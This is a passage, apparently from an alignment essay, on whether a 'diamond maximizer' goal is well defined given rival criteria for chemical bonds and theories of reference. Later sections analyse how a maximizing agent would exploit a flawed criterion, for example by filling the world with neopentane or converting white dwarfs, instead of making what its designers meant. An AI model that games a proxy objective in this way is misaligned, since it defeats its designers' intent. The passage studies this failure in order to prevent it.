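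Ranking the criteria by how much they predict would depend on which predictions one cared about, since a chemist planning a reaction and a physicist measuring vibrations need different predictions. Experiments show whether each prediction is correct, but not which predictions matter most. Beni's objection therefore applies to the choice of criterion, even if Seifert has answered it for individual generalizations.

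"Indispensable" may have a stricter reading than the one Seifert uses. Where the density and orbital criteria give the same list of bonds, as they do in ordinary diamond, a chemist could use either one, so only the list itself is indispensable. On this reading, the criteria track a single thing, the network of connections on which they agree. That network covers most of organic chemistry and almost all of a gemstone, but it leaves out propellane and the one-electron bond. This is probably the best case for a common referent, but it works only where the criteria already agree.

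The constructive interference that Li, Ding and colleagues describe might well be a common cause of bonding, but it depends on the choice of fragments, so it doesn't determine the list of bonds.

### Structure as abstraction

Hendry describes such a list precisely. If A is the set of atoms in a molecule, the molecule's bond structure is mathematically a set G of pairs of atoms in A. The diamond goal needs this set as an input, since nᵢ is then the number of pairs in G that join atom i to another carbon atom.

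Hendry adds that a bond structure is more than a set of pairs, because a particular physical relation must generate it. Defining that relation as whatever produces the right diagrams would be "an abdication" of the search for what a bond is. An agent that copied chemists' diagrams could reproduce G for familiar molecules but would have no principle for extending it to unfamiliar ones.

He argues that chemists obtain structures by abstraction. They choose a range of conditions and consider only the relations between atoms that stay the same throughout that range. A molecule of cyclohexane, C₆H₁₂, changes shape many thousands of times a second, but the same atoms stay connected. Widening the range of conditions can only remove relations from the structure. A substance's weakest structure consists of the relations that persist in all the conditions under which the substance exists.

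Structure also depends on scale. Over less time than one vibration takes, the molecules in ice have disordered positions, but their average positions over longer periods are regular. Whether two structures count as different can depend on temperature. In some molecules made of two linked rings, bulky side groups stop the rings from turning past each other, so two mirror-image forms remain distinct. Above a certain temperature, the rings turn freely and the distinction disappears.

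Hendry denies that this makes structure a fiction. Charges, masses and distances are real, and although our interests guide the selection, "we are selecting only among the real". Hendry (2023) later gives an explicitly pluralist account of structure. Hendry's argument that structure is real is convincing, but a utility function also requires someone to make the selection.

Yudkowsky's definition seems to require an answer at every instant about whether atoms are bonded, but a structure that consists of stable relations exists only over some interval. Diamond's atoms can vibrate about 40 trillion times a second. The designers would have to choose the length of the interval and the range of conditions over which the relations must be stable. An atom's four bonds all survive ordinary changes in temperature, but not all of them survive at about 2,000 °C, where diamond turns into graphite even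 without air. Depending on the range, the atom would score for the connections it has now or only for those it would keep if heated.

### Degrees of bonding

*The Fuzzy Logic of the Chemical Bond* (2025) argues that both of Hendry's conceptions are vague, because they are open to the paradox of the heap. Two hydrogen atoms 0.74 ångströms apart are bonded. Moving them a thousandth of an ångström further apart never seems to break the bond, but after ten thousand such steps they are plainly unbonded. The paper proposes a function that gives every pair of atoms a degree of bonding according to their spatial arrangement, and supports the argument with quantum calculations for H₂.

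This is a sensible way to treat a stretched bond, and it means the designers don't need an arbitrary cut-off. But they still have to choose which function to use. Chemists already have several graded measures, such as bond order and the delocalization index, and these can give different values for the same pair of atoms.

Degrees of bonding also make "exactly four" harder to interpret. Suppose a carbon atom in diamond is bonded to each of its four nearest neighbours to degree 1 and to each of its twelve next-nearest neighbours to degree 0.1. To count as diamond, it must be bonded to the four and not bonded to the twelve, and each "not bonded" is true to degree 0.9. Fuzzy logic has more than one rule for combining such statements. One rule makes the combination as true as its least true part, so the atom counts as diamond to degree 0.9. Another multiplies the degrees, which gives 0.9¹², or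 about 0.28. With multiplication, even tiny degrees of bonding to the other 10²² atoms in a gem could bring the result close to zero.

### What the diamond goal would refer to

If Coulson's denial is taken literally, the diamond goal refers to nothing and every future scores zero. Weisberg's idealized model offers a way to avoid this, because a utility function can use a term that doesn't name an object, just as a navigator can calculate when a ship crosses the equator. The designers could define nᵢ as the number of carbon neighbours an atom has in the Lewis structure that best fits the quantum state. They would then have to specify a measure of fit, and different measures could still give different results for propellane.

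On the structural conception, the goal refers to the local regions of electron density that join a carbon atom to particular neighbours. This suits ordinary diamond, and it is the only one of the accounts on which counting an atom's bonds is as simple as the definition suggests. If some bonds join more than two atoms, the designers would need an additional rule for identifying an atom's neighbours from those bonds.

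On the energetic conception, the goal can refer only to a property of the whole crystal or molecule, so the designers would have to replace the count of bonds with a score for whole pieces of matter. Energy alone would favour graphite, so the score would also have to include geometry, perhaps by requiring four other carbon nuclei at about 1.54 ångströms. That would be a different goal, which carbon nuclei stripped of their electrons would meet whenever they were at the right distances.

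On Seifert's and Hendry's accounts, the goal can refer to more than one thing. Each admissible criterion for a bond gives its own bond count and therefore its own utility function, and each of these functions measures something real. Neither account picks out a single function. Hendry leaves the choice to the interests of whoever is describing the substance, and Yudkowsky's definition doesn't say whose interests those should be.

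## What a term refers to when several candidates fit

People still use words such as "temperature", "water" and "mass", although newer theories have replaced the ones in which the words were first used. Philosophers have proposed general rules for what a word refers to after such a change. For "covalently bonded", different rules give different numbers of referents.

### Bridge laws

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel treats reduction as the explanation of one science's laws by a theory that usually comes from another. The puzzling cases, which he calls heterogeneous, are those in which the reduced science uses a term that the explaining theory lacks. His example is temperature, which is not a term in the mechanics of molecules.

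Mechanics does have consequences for gases. If N molecules with an average kinetic energy E bounce around in a container of volume V, they exert a pressure p such that

pV = ⅔NE

Experiments show that pV = NkT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. To derive this from the mechanical result, one has to add the statement that E = (3/2)kT. Philosophers call such a statement a bridge law and usually regard it as an extra hypothesis. But the gas law largely determines which statement to add, since the law would not follow if someone identified temperature with, for example, the square of the kinetic energy.

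The laws of chemistry leave more choice about bonds. A bridge law based on shared electron pairs and one based on electron density would both let a chemist derive that C₅H₁₂ has three isomers. Nagel's approach therefore gives "bonded" one referent only after someone has chosen the bridge law.

### Defining a term by its role

The philosopher David Lewis (not the chemist Gilbert Lewis) denied that bridge laws always need a separate hypothesis. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), he gives a method for defining the new terms of any theory:

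1. Write the theory as one long sentence, T[bonded], in which every other word is one that people already understood.
2. Replace the new term with a variable, to get T[x].
3. Define "bonded" as the one and only x for which T[x] is true.

For bonds, x would be a relation between atoms. T might include the claims that x links each carbon atom in diamond to four others, that separating linked atoms takes energy, and that linked atoms usually share a pair of electrons. If physicists found that exactly one relation fits this description, the bridge law would follow from their theory and the definition.

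If nothing comes close to fitting a term, the term names nothing. David Lewis's example is "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning materials released. If one thing nearly fits, the term may name that. Lewis held in 1970 that a term also names nothing if several things fit, because any choice among them would be arbitrary and scientists can reasonably hope for a unique fit. By this rule, the diamond goal might refer to nothing because too many relations fit.

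Lewis's own paper suggests testing his rule by seeing what people say when they learn that several things fit a theory. The rule is supported if they call the theory false and wrong if they still call it true. Chemists know about the rival bond criteria and still regard their structural formulas as correct, which counts against the rule. A blog post, *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms*, calls it "much worse than he realised". Lewis later changed his mind. *Reduction of Mind* (1994) suggests that a term with two equally good candidates is ambiguous, like "the moon of Mars", since Mars has two moons.

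One could try to remove the ambiguity by adding to T. For example, adding that the facing hydrogen atoms in phenanthrene are not bonded would exclude the bond-path criterion. But David Lewis notes that a stronger theory is more likely to have nothing that fits it, and chemists don't agree on what to add about propellane. Papineau (1996) adds in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that nothing seems to decide which assumptions belong to a term's definition. A one-electron bond is possible if sharing a pair of electrons is only typical of covalent bonds, but not if it is part of what "covalent bond" means.

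David Lewis was not troubled by a moderate amount of indecision about what a term refers to. He observed that nobody can say exactly where simmering ends and boiling begins, yet boiling is still a physical process. Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, adds that such indecision is harmless "within limits". Indecision about "bonded" is harmless for the familiar compounds of carbon, but it might not be for unfamiliar compounds that a powerful agent could make.

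### Reference by sample

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that many terms refer through samples. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagines a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a complicated formula, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew any chemistry, so an Earthling and his double could have had exactly the same beliefs about what they called "water". Putnam holds that the Earthling's word nevertheless referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. When someone points to a glass and calls the contents water, the word applies to whatever is the same liquid as that sample. What counts as the same liquid is a theoretical question that scientists may take a long time to answer.

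On this view, "bonded" would apply to any two atoms related in the same way as the atoms in the samples, for example two neighbours in a diamond.

A term defined by samples can have several candidate meanings because each sample has many properties. Two neighbouring atoms in diamond have a bond path between them, share about one electron pair, resist separation and are 1.54 ångströms apart. Any of these could be the relation that other atoms must share to count as bonded. Further study of diamond won't settle which one it is, because the density and orbital criteria agree about diamond and disagree about propellane, which was not one of the samples.

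Someone might reply that only one of these relations is a natural kind, a real division in nature. *Externalism without Essentialism* describes a strict version of this view, on which natural kinds don't depend on anyone's interests, and two kinds can share members only if one contains the other. The rival lists of bonds share members, but neither contains the other. Two helium atoms have a bond path but less than half a shared pair, while an iron compound lacks bond paths where most chemists assume there are bonds. So at most one of the lists could be a natural kind, but the rule doesn't determine which.

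The word "acid", one of Putnam's own examples, has a similar history. In *Is Semantics Possible*, Putnam (1970) includes it among words for classes whose usual features have a common underlying explanation. Chemists now define an acid in two main ways, as something that gives up a hydrogen nucleus or as something that accepts a pair of electrons. Boron trifluoride contains no hydrogen but readily accepts electrons, so it is an acid only by the second definition. Chemists therefore specify which kind of acid they mean.

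Reference by sample works much better for "water" or "carbon" than for "bonded". *Meaning spaces* distinguishes sparse from dense sets of possible meanings, and associates sparse sets with scientific realism and dense ones with antirealism. Atoms have whole numbers of protons, so no element lies between carbon and nitrogen that "carbon" could mean instead. But a threshold for electron density can have any value, and each value gives a slightly different meaning of "bonded". Reference by sample therefore gives "bonded" one referent only if one of these relations is more natural than the others, and otherwise leaves several.

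### Partial reference and supervaluation

Hartry Field accepted that a term can have several referents at once. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1973 that "mass", as Newton's followers used it, partially refers to two quantities in relativity theory. Proper mass, m, is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass depends on an object's speed v:

m_rel = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

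where c is the speed of light. Newton's followers believed that mass was the same for every observer, which is true of proper mass. They also believed that momentum was mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass. For an airliner, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion. At 87 percent of the speed of light, relativistic mass is about twice proper mass.

"Covalently bonded" could partially refer to each relation that fits what chemists believe about bonds. This would explain how chemists can communicate without settling the word's meaning, since the relations agree in most of the cases they discuss. The drawback is that the diamond goal becomes a set of utility functions, and an agent would need a further rule to act on them.

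Supervaluation is a way to decide which statements containing such a term are true. A statement is true if it holds on every acceptable way of making the term precise, false if it holds on none, and otherwise indeterminate. If C is the set of acceptable bond criteria and N_c(s) is the number of diamond atoms that criterion c finds in a state s, then s contains more diamond than s′ if

N_c(s) > N_c(s′) for every c in C

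Suppose C contains three criteria: a bond path, a density of at least 0.20 electrons per cubic bohr, and half a shared pair. A propellane molecule scores 2, 0 and 2 on these, and an atom inside a diamond scores 1 on each. The criteria disagree about whether the molecule contains more diamond than the atom, so this is indeterminate. But three atoms inside a diamond definitely contain more than the molecule, because they score 3 on each criterion. It is also definitely true that the molecule's two disputed carbon atoms either both count or both don't, because the molecule is symmetrical.

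This result is attractive because it keeps what chemists agree on and leaves open what they disagree about. But if every acceptable criterion has a cut-off, it has the odd consequence that the statement "a stretched bond breaks at some exact length" is true, even though no statement that it breaks at a particular length is true.

The results also depend on which criteria count as acceptable. If C also included either a density threshold of 0.25, just above the value measured in diamond, or the literal force test, it would no longer be true that a gemstone contains any diamond. The obvious reason to exclude both is that any acceptable criterion must classify a diamond as diamond, but that reason relies on the sample again.

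### Describing diamond or pointing to it

The designers could show the agent a diamond instead of a sample bond and ask for more of that stuff. The table compares this with Yudkowsky's description.

| Case | "Carbon bonded to exactly four carbons" | "More of this stuff" |
|---|---|---|
| Neopentane gas | Scores one per molecule | Excluded |
| Propellane | Depends on the bond criterion | Excluded |
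| Atoms on a diamond's surface | Excluded | Included as part of the stone |
| Atoms around a vacancy | May depend on the bond criterion | Included as part of the stone |
| Diamond made of pure carbon-13 | Included | Depends on whether isotopes matter |
| Hexagonal diamond | Included | Depends on whether the order of the layers matters |
| Graphite | Excluded | Excluded only if the arrangement of atoms matters |
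| Diamond stretched almost to breaking | Depends on the bond criterion | Depends on how much strain is allowed |

Defining diamond by a sample resolves the cases on which the bond criteria disagreed, because a strange small molecule is plainly not the same substance as a gemstone. But it also brings back ambiguities that the description had ruled out. Graphite and diamond are both carbon, so an agent that took the sample to mean "carbon" could make soot instead of diamond. Showing the agent a piece of graphite labelled "not this" would help prevent that misreading, but not every other one.

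Hao describes a similar trade-off in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*. Descriptive theories of reference have trouble explaining how terms keep their referents when scientific theories change, while critics say that causal theories, the best known of which is Kripke's, make reference too easy. Hao proposes combining the two approaches. With a combined approach, designers might define the diamond goal as carbon, identified by its number of protons, arranged as in the sample. This definition excludes soot and propellane without mentioning bonds, but the designers would still need to decide how far an arrangement can differ from the sample's.

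Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls the general task concept extrapolation. In a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he contrasts a car painted a slightly different colour, which is obviously still a car, with extreme changes of ontology, where "it's really not clear what to do". A second gemstone is like the repainted car, and hexagonal diamond is probably not much harder to classify. The strained crystal is harder to classify because its atomic arrangement changes continuously.

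### Rescuing the utility function

Theories of reference aim to describe what words refer to, whereas Yudkowsky's principle of rescuing the utility function concerns what an agent should value after its ontology changes. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* illustrates the principle with people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is disordered kinetic energy. The principle recommends that they decide warmth was made of moving particles all along and go on valuing it, rather than conclude that warmth doesn't exist and that nothing they valued was ever real. More generally, under this principle, an agent that learns that X consists of Y should by default feel about Y as it felt about X.

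Arbital explicitly calls this a normative principle. Physics can show what heat consists of, but not whether heat must be fundamental and irreducible to be valuable. Consistency doesn't settle the matter either, because someone who has stopped caring about warmth and someone who now values kinetic energy are both consistent, and neither has a reason to adopt the other's values. The argument is meant for people who are still confused and would presumably rather not end up valuing nothing.

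For the diamond goal, the principle rules out the response that bonds are unreal and every future scores zero, but it doesn't determine which bond criterion to use. Arbital describes a harder case in which people had valued both the heat of a fireplace and the "heat" of chili peppers as warmth. They might decide that there are two valuable kinds of warm thing. Similarly, two atoms could count as bonded if they met any of the criteria. But if the literal force test were one of those criteria, a gemstone would again score zero.

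Even warmth may have more than one definition in physics. In quantum mechanics, atoms are never completely still, and at absolute zero the atoms of a diamond have roughly as much kinetic energy as those of helium gas at 400 °C. An agent that valued kinetic energy as such would consider that diamond warm. Arbital's word "disordered" might exclude this motion, but someone would have to define the word.

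One of Arbital's two aids for difficult cases is to imagine having always known the truth and ask what one would then have grown up valuing. This doesn't help much with bonds, because today's chemists learn quantum mechanics as students and still disagree about propellane.

The other aid is to return to an earlier stage of thinking. If people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, came to value the fluid, and then learned that it doesn't exist, they could go back to their original feelings about warmth and start again. They wouldn't have to find the nearest thing to caloric. The designers of the diamond maximizer could similarly drop the bond definition and return to the material they had in mind, which would lead them to the sample. But Arbital distinguishes theories based on a factual mistake from theories that are merely hard to translate, and it leaves open which of the hard-to-translate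 theories to preserve. The definition of diamond is imprecise rather than mistaken, so the designers could reasonably keep it.

Two agents could therefore start with the same goal and rescue it differently. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) gives an example in which two people who object to coercion learn that a mind consists of parts that put pressure on one another. One decides to care only about coercion between people, while the other also tries to avoid it within his own mind. According to the essay, there is probably no single reasonable answer.

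### Which values are stable

Richard Ngo, another writer on AI safety, has asked which human values would survive a much better understanding of the world. He worries that many would not, because they began as rough rules of thumb. For example, someone who disapproves of betting may learn that every action with an uncertain outcome is a kind of bet. The disapproval is then hard to maintain, because it would also apply to everyday actions such as getting out of bed.

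One reader replied that betting is still a distinct category because gambling involves high risks and buying groceries doesn't. The force test for bonds has the same problem, and solving it also requires someone to choose a threshold.

Other readers argued that real values are robust. People did not stop caring about one another when they learned that humans are made of atoms. These readers held that if the object of a value turns out not to exist, either something in the new ontology corresponds to it, or the person actually valued something that went along with it, such as the sense of purpose that comes with religious faith. Critics answered that this need not be true of every agent. A robot that cared only about pleasure, and then learned that no being in its universe could have experiences, would have nothing left to value. The defenders accepted this, but said that the robot would have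 the same values as before and its universe would be worthless to it.

The diamond maximizer is more like the robot than like a person who has lost their faith. A jeweller who became confused about bonds could fall back on the reasons for wanting diamonds, such as hardness, sparkle or price. The maximizer values only the number of four-bonded carbon atoms, so its designers would have to supply such reasons.

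## Whether ambiguity matters to an agent that maximizes

The designers may not need to settle what "bonded" means if every reasonable answer leads the agent to make the same thing. Yudkowsky's remark that "any crisp definition will do" amounts to an argument with three premises:

- Every reasonable bond criterion is exact, so it gives a definite answer for each pair of atoms.
- All of these criteria count the atoms inside an ordinary diamond.
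- None of them gives a higher score to something that people would not recognise as diamond.

If all three are true, the designers can pick any criterion and the agent will make diamond.

A criterion is easy to make exact, because a cut-off turns any graded measure into a yes or a no. The density and orbital criteria agree about ordinary diamond, but the literal force test gives it a score of zero. If the force test is excluded for that reason, agreement about diamond becomes a condition for including a criterion. That agreement then shows little about how the criteria classify anything else, so the argument depends mainly on the claim about higher scores.

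### Why a maximizer finds the exceptions

A powerful agent chooses from far more states than chemists have ever compared, and it picks the one with the highest score. If a criterion gives even one reachable state far too high a score, the agent will choose that state, even if anyone else would be unlikely to find it.

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes this semi-formally. A programmer considers some plans, finds that plan π₁ has the highest expected utility, and sees that π₁ would be good. The agent searches a larger set and finds a plan π₀ with

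E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁]

although π₀ is much worse by the programmer's own standards. The article's example is a proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that an AI should maximize improvements in how far it can compress its sensory data. He expected this to produce science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would do better to build a device that encrypts long, regular strings of digits and then reveals the key.

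Such plans tend to be extreme as well as unexpected. *Edge instantiation* cites an observation by the AI researcher Stuart Russell that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the others to extreme values. For example, an agent that maximizes the number of smiling faces will make each face as small as it can. A random interpretation of "smile" might or might not be odd, but a maximizer will systematically choose an odd one. The article assumes that human values are complicated, because if a goal were fully specified, the highest-scoring plan would be what people wanted. Even the diamond goal is not fully specified without a settled criterion for what counts as a bond.

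Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this kind of failure extremal Goodhart and distinguish two causes. A rule may fit the observed cases only roughly, with errors that grow outside their range. Or the rule may be correct for the observed cases, while a different process operates elsewhere, as when the relationship between wind speed and height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Bond criteria can fail in both ways. The formula fitted to estrone fails in the first way when it gives widely separated atoms almost a third of a bond. The second kind of failure would occur in matter so dense that it contains no atoms.

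However, maximizing an imperfect measure is not always harmful. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two good things, x and y, whose true value is x + y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An agent that maximizes only x ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, for a true value of about 4.25. That is a loss if it started with 3 of each, a true value of 6, but a gain if it started with 2 of each, a true value of 4. In other examples, maximizing the measure also maximizes the true value. For diamond, the outcome therefore depends on whether anything scores so well, or takes so few resources to make, that the agent would give up ordinary diamond for it.

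### Where the physics counts against the worry

The form of the diamond score gives some protection. Each carbon nucleus adds at most one year to the score for each year on its own clock, so under any criterion c,

U_c ≤ Σᵢ ∫ dτᵢ

Almost every atom in a large diamond reaches this limit under the density and orbital criteria, so no other arrangement of the same carbon can score noticeably higher. The molecules on which the criteria disagree score much lower: propellane gets at most two for its five carbon atoms, and the pyramid made from hexamethylbenzene at most five for its twelve. Surface atoms score nothing, so the agent has a reason to prefer large crystals to small ones, unlike an agent that maximizes smiling faces, which has a reason to prefer small ones.

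The agent would therefore choose an exotic state only if it were easier to make or maintain, or let the agent use more carbon. This could still happen if the criterion is precise but badly chosen. An agent that added up bond orders could make graphite instead of diamond, and one that used the literal force test would prefer small molecules to diamond.

Compressing carbon doesn't directly raise the score, because the score counts atoms, not the space they occupy. In BC8, the dense form that theorists predict, each atom still has four nearest neighbours. But high pressure undermines fixed electron-density thresholds. In ordinary diamond, the four outer electrons of each atom have an average density of about 0.10 per cubic bohr, half the 0.20 that Matta and Boyd associate with covalent bonds. Squeezing diamond to half its volume, which takes roughly ten million atmospheres, raises the average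 above 0.20, so a density of 0.20 between two atoms no longer distinguishes a bond from its surroundings.

An energy threshold fails in the other direction. Compression stores energy in the crystal, and a rough estimate from diamond's stiffness suggests that at about 14 million atmospheres its atoms would have more energy than free atoms. Under a criterion that requires bonded atoms to have less energy than free ones, the crystal would then have no bonds, even if every atom still had four close neighbours.

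The agent has no obvious reason to create such pressures. A ball of diamond would have to be tens of thousands of kilometres across for its own weight to produce them at the centre, and the agent could make several smaller balls instead. The requirement of exactly four neighbours also helps, because if pressure makes a criterion too lenient, the atom will usually count as having more than four neighbours and score zero.

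White dwarfs are a more interesting case because they already contain enormous amounts of carbon. A white dwarf is the remnant of a star like the Sun, usually made mostly of carbon and oxygen, and it crystallizes from the centre outwards as it cools. At a typical density of a tonne per cubic centimetre, the nuclei are about 0.03 ångströms apart, some fifty times closer than in diamond. The electrons move freely through the crystal with energies of up to about 140,000 electronvolts, while a carbon nucleus binds even its innermost electron with only about 490 electronvolts. The interior therefore contains carbon nuclei but no carbon atoms in the chemist's sense, although journalists sometimes describe these stars as giant diamonds.

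It also has the wrong structure. Physicists expect the nuclei to form a body-centred cubic crystal, in which each nucleus has eight nearest neighbours. In pure carbon, the crystal's symmetry puts the neighbours into equivalent groups of at least six. A criterion applied to the average positions must include or exclude each group as a whole, so it can never count exactly four neighbours as bonded.

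The oxygen spoils this argument. Yudkowsky's definition requires four *carbon* neighbours and doesn't limit neighbours of other kinds. Suppose that half the nuclei are carbon, placed at random, and that a lenient criterion treats all eight nearest neighbours as bonded. The share of carbon nuclei with exactly four carbon neighbours is then

C(8, 4) / 2⁸ = 70/256 ≈ 27 percent

The crystal meets a density threshold of 0.20 everywhere, because its electron density is more than 200,000 times higher. Its nuclei could even be arranged like those in a compound of sodium and thallium, so that every carbon has exactly four carbon and four oxygen neighbours. The carbon nuclei would then form a miniature copy of diamond's lattice. But the crystal would not meet a criterion that required compact electron pairs between neighbours, because it would have none.

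So the criteria diverge here, and the star takes few resources to use because it already exists. Taking it apart to make real diamond would require roughly half a million electronvolts per nucleus, tens of thousands of times the energy that holds a diamond together. But making one carbon nucleus from hydrogen releases about 87 million electronvolts, so an agent that can do that on a large scale would have enough energy to dismantle white dwarfs. It would also have a reason to, because nearly every carbon nucleus in diamond counts toward the score, compared with about a quarter in the random mixture. Gravity also slows clocks inside the star by at least one part in ten thousand, which lowers the score of anything left there. An agent with a lenient criterion might leave white dwarfs alone for a while, but it would probably make ordinary diamond in the end.

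None of these candidates clearly beats diamond under the better criteria, which makes Yudkowsky's claim plausible for this goal. This is because the goal counts atoms and caps what each atom can contribute, and diamond already almost reaches the cap, not because the goal is crisp. These features give less protection when energy or time runs out before carbon does, because the agent may then prefer an inferior state that it can make in larger quantities.

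### Acting on several criteria at once

Designers who are unsure about the criteria could have the agent consider several. Suppose an agent has a fixed amount of energy and can make one of three things: good diamond slowly, strained diamond quickly, or a dense exotic material with very little energy. Criteria A and B are lenient, and criterion C is strict.

| Plan | A | B | C | Average | Minimum |
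|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diamond | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Strained diamond | 150 | 150 | 95 | 132 | 95 |
| Dense exotic material | 240 | 240 | 0 | 160 | 0 |

Averaging favours the exotic material because high enough scores on two criteria compensate for a zero on the third. The exotic plan keeps its lead until C has almost half the total weight. Including further lenient criteria similar to A and B would increase that lead without adding evidence about what diamond is.

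Maximizing the minimum score favours ordinary diamond over strained diamond here, but the agent gives up 50 points on both A and B to avoid losing 5 on C. A single bad criterion can also determine the result. If the literal force test is among the criteria, ordinary diamond has a minimum of zero. An isolated neopentane molecule scores five by the force test and one by the others, so its minimum is one. An agent that maximized the minimum would therefore fill the world with neopentane, whereas one that averaged the force test with the other three criteria in the earlier comparison would still make diamond.

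Taking the minimum of the totals also doesn't ensure that the criteria agree on which atoms count. Suppose that 100 atoms meet criterion A and a different 100 meet criterion B. The minimum is 100, although no atom meets both. If the designers want agreement, the agent should count only the atoms that meet every criterion. That rule is itself a single crisp criterion, so the designers still have to choose one, though this one is strict.

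Another approach is to stay close to known samples. Arbital calls this conservatism, which means permitting only what lies within approved boundaries instead of searching everywhere and forbidding a few bad options. The designers could allow only crystals with diamond's usual bond lengths, at moderate pressures. They would have to choose the limits, but not decide whether a white dwarf contains bonds. Such caution usually lowers the achievable score a lot, but here the loss is small as long as carbon is the limiting resource, because ordinary diamond already scores close to the maximum.

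Banning bad outcomes one at a time is less promising. *Edge instantiation* argues that after each ban, the best remaining plan is likely to be another extreme one. Setting a modest target doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that only has to fill a cauldron with four buckets of water may be 99.9 percent sure it has succeeded, and still build helpers that keep refilling the cauldron to raise its confidence to 99.99 percent.

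The agent could also ask its programmers. It would only have to ask about kinds of material for which the criteria lead to different plans, not about every atom. In the example, asking whether the dense material counts would be enough. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on what kind of doubt the agent has.

### Is indeterminacy a kind of uncertainty?

Averaging treats the criteria as rival hypotheses, one of which is correct. This makes sense if "bonded" has an exact boundary that nobody knows. Some philosophers, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that all vague words have such boundaries. But if there were no fact about whether the two central atoms in propellane are bonded, even given everything about its electrons, a probability of one half would not describe uncertainty about any fact.

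In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), the philosopher Robert Williams develops an alternative with a story about Alpha, a man about to enter a machine. Someone called Omega will come out, and it will be indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself. He can either pay for an investment that will make Omega rich or keep the money for a party.

| Choice | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is not Alpha |
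|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

If there were a 50 percent chance that Alpha would survive, investing would have an expected value of 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest. Williams thinks indeterminacy is different. He calls each acceptable way of settling the question a sharpening, and each sharpening has its own best choice. Under a rule called Caprice, Alpha may do whatever is best on at least one sharpening. Williams adds that Alpha should choose between the sharpenings at random.

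This approach rules out compromise. Williams imagines a patient on the borderline between life and death, for whom doctors can provide an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. If the doctors were merely uncertain whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment might be a sensible hedge. If the patient's status is indeterminate, the approach forbids the cheap treatment, because the excellent one is best for a living patient and no treatment is best for a dead one. In *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, Williams makes a similar point about belief, using a case where every sharpening supports a confidence of either 1 or 0.5, so a compromise of 0.75 is definitely wrong.

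Of the three plans, Caprice permits ordinary diamond and the dense material but forbids strained diamond, which is not the best plan under any criterion. The agent must also be consistent over time. In one of Williams's examples, Alpha invests and then accepts half his money back to cancel the deal, which leaves him 5 points worse off than if he had never invested, whoever Omega is. An agent that changed criteria halfway through could similarly make the dense material and then use up resources turning it into diamond, ending up with less diamond than if it had made diamond from the start.

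A more troubling consequence of Caprice is that it can forbid the agent from asking the programmers. Suppose the agent would follow their answer and thinks they are equally likely to accept or reject the dense material. By criterion A, asking has an expected score of (240 + 100)/2 = 170, which is less than the 240 from making the dense material at once. By criterion C, asking scores (0 + 100)/2 = 50, less than the 100 from making diamond at once. Asking is not best under any criterion, so Caprice forbids it. Williams accepts the same result for flipping a coin, which his theory forbids even when Alpha would get extra money for doing so.

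If the agent is instead uncertain which criterion its programmers intended, it benefits from asking them. With equal weights and a reliable answer, the expected score is ⅔ × 240 + ⅓ × 100, or about 193, compared with 160 for the best plan without asking. This is a strong reason to define the goal by what the programmers would accept. The agent can usually find out what they would say about a given material, even though it may be indeterminate whether propellane's central atoms are bonded.

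Williams's later paper *Indeterminate Oughts* describes an imaginary bower bird that values only the number of blue objects. It can add one object that is definitely blue or two that are borderline. It should add the definitely blue one if borderline cases don't count, and the other two if they count in full. If truth comes in degrees, two objects that are each blue to degree 0.6 are worth 1.2, which is more than the one definitely blue object, but at degree 0.4 they are worth only 0.8. These three options correspond to counting an atom only if all the criteria accept it, if any does, or in proportion to how many do. The instruction to maximize blue objects doesn't determine which option to use.

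Williams favors the view that someone who has to act on an indeterminate matter makes a judgement call and sticks to it. Nobody who stays neutral can say the call was wrong, but a good agent avoids such calls when it can. For example, if you have promised a bird something blue and have a clearly blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork, you should give it the spoon.

For a goal such as "make some diamond", ordinary diamond is like the spoon, because every reasonable criterion counts it. But a maximizer has to make as much diamond as possible, and in the example making ordinary diamond is not the best plan under either A or B. A maximizer therefore lacks the kind of safe option that someone keeping a promise has.

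### Who decides the edge cases

One can object that all these rules involve a value judgement disguised as a technical choice. Whoever selects the criteria, their weights or the limits around the samples decides which states are worth making. The same is true in the carbon-14 case. The judgement is especially hard to notice in averaging, because the weights look like probabilities even when they don't describe any unknown fact.

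The objection is correct, but it doesn't justify leaving the choice to the agent. Few people care whether a strained crystal or an odd hydrocarbon counts as diamond, so the designers can decide more or less as they please. But they have to decide before the agent starts to maximize, or keep it within familiar cases until they do.

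## Finding the concept of a bond in a learned world model

Suppose the designers settle on a bond criterion, such as half a shared electron pair. To apply it, the agent has to find the nuclei and electrons in its world model. A quantum chemist's program stores them in a format its author chose. But a learned model consists of millions or billions of numbers that a training program adjusted until the model's predictions were good, and nobody has labelled the ones that describe carbon.

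### Searching for a structure or a cause

Arbital suggests writing a program that searches the model for a described structure. For diamond, it would look for a thing that is made of six smaller things of one type (electrons), six of another (protons) and six of a third (neutrons), and that shares some of its electrons with four similar things arranged in a tetrahedron. The designers could run the program again whenever the agent revised its model, because it looks for a pattern rather than a particular place in memory. But someone would still have to define "shares", which is the criterion for a bond. A literal search for six neutrons would also miss carbon-13 and carbon-14, which Yudkowsky's definition includes.

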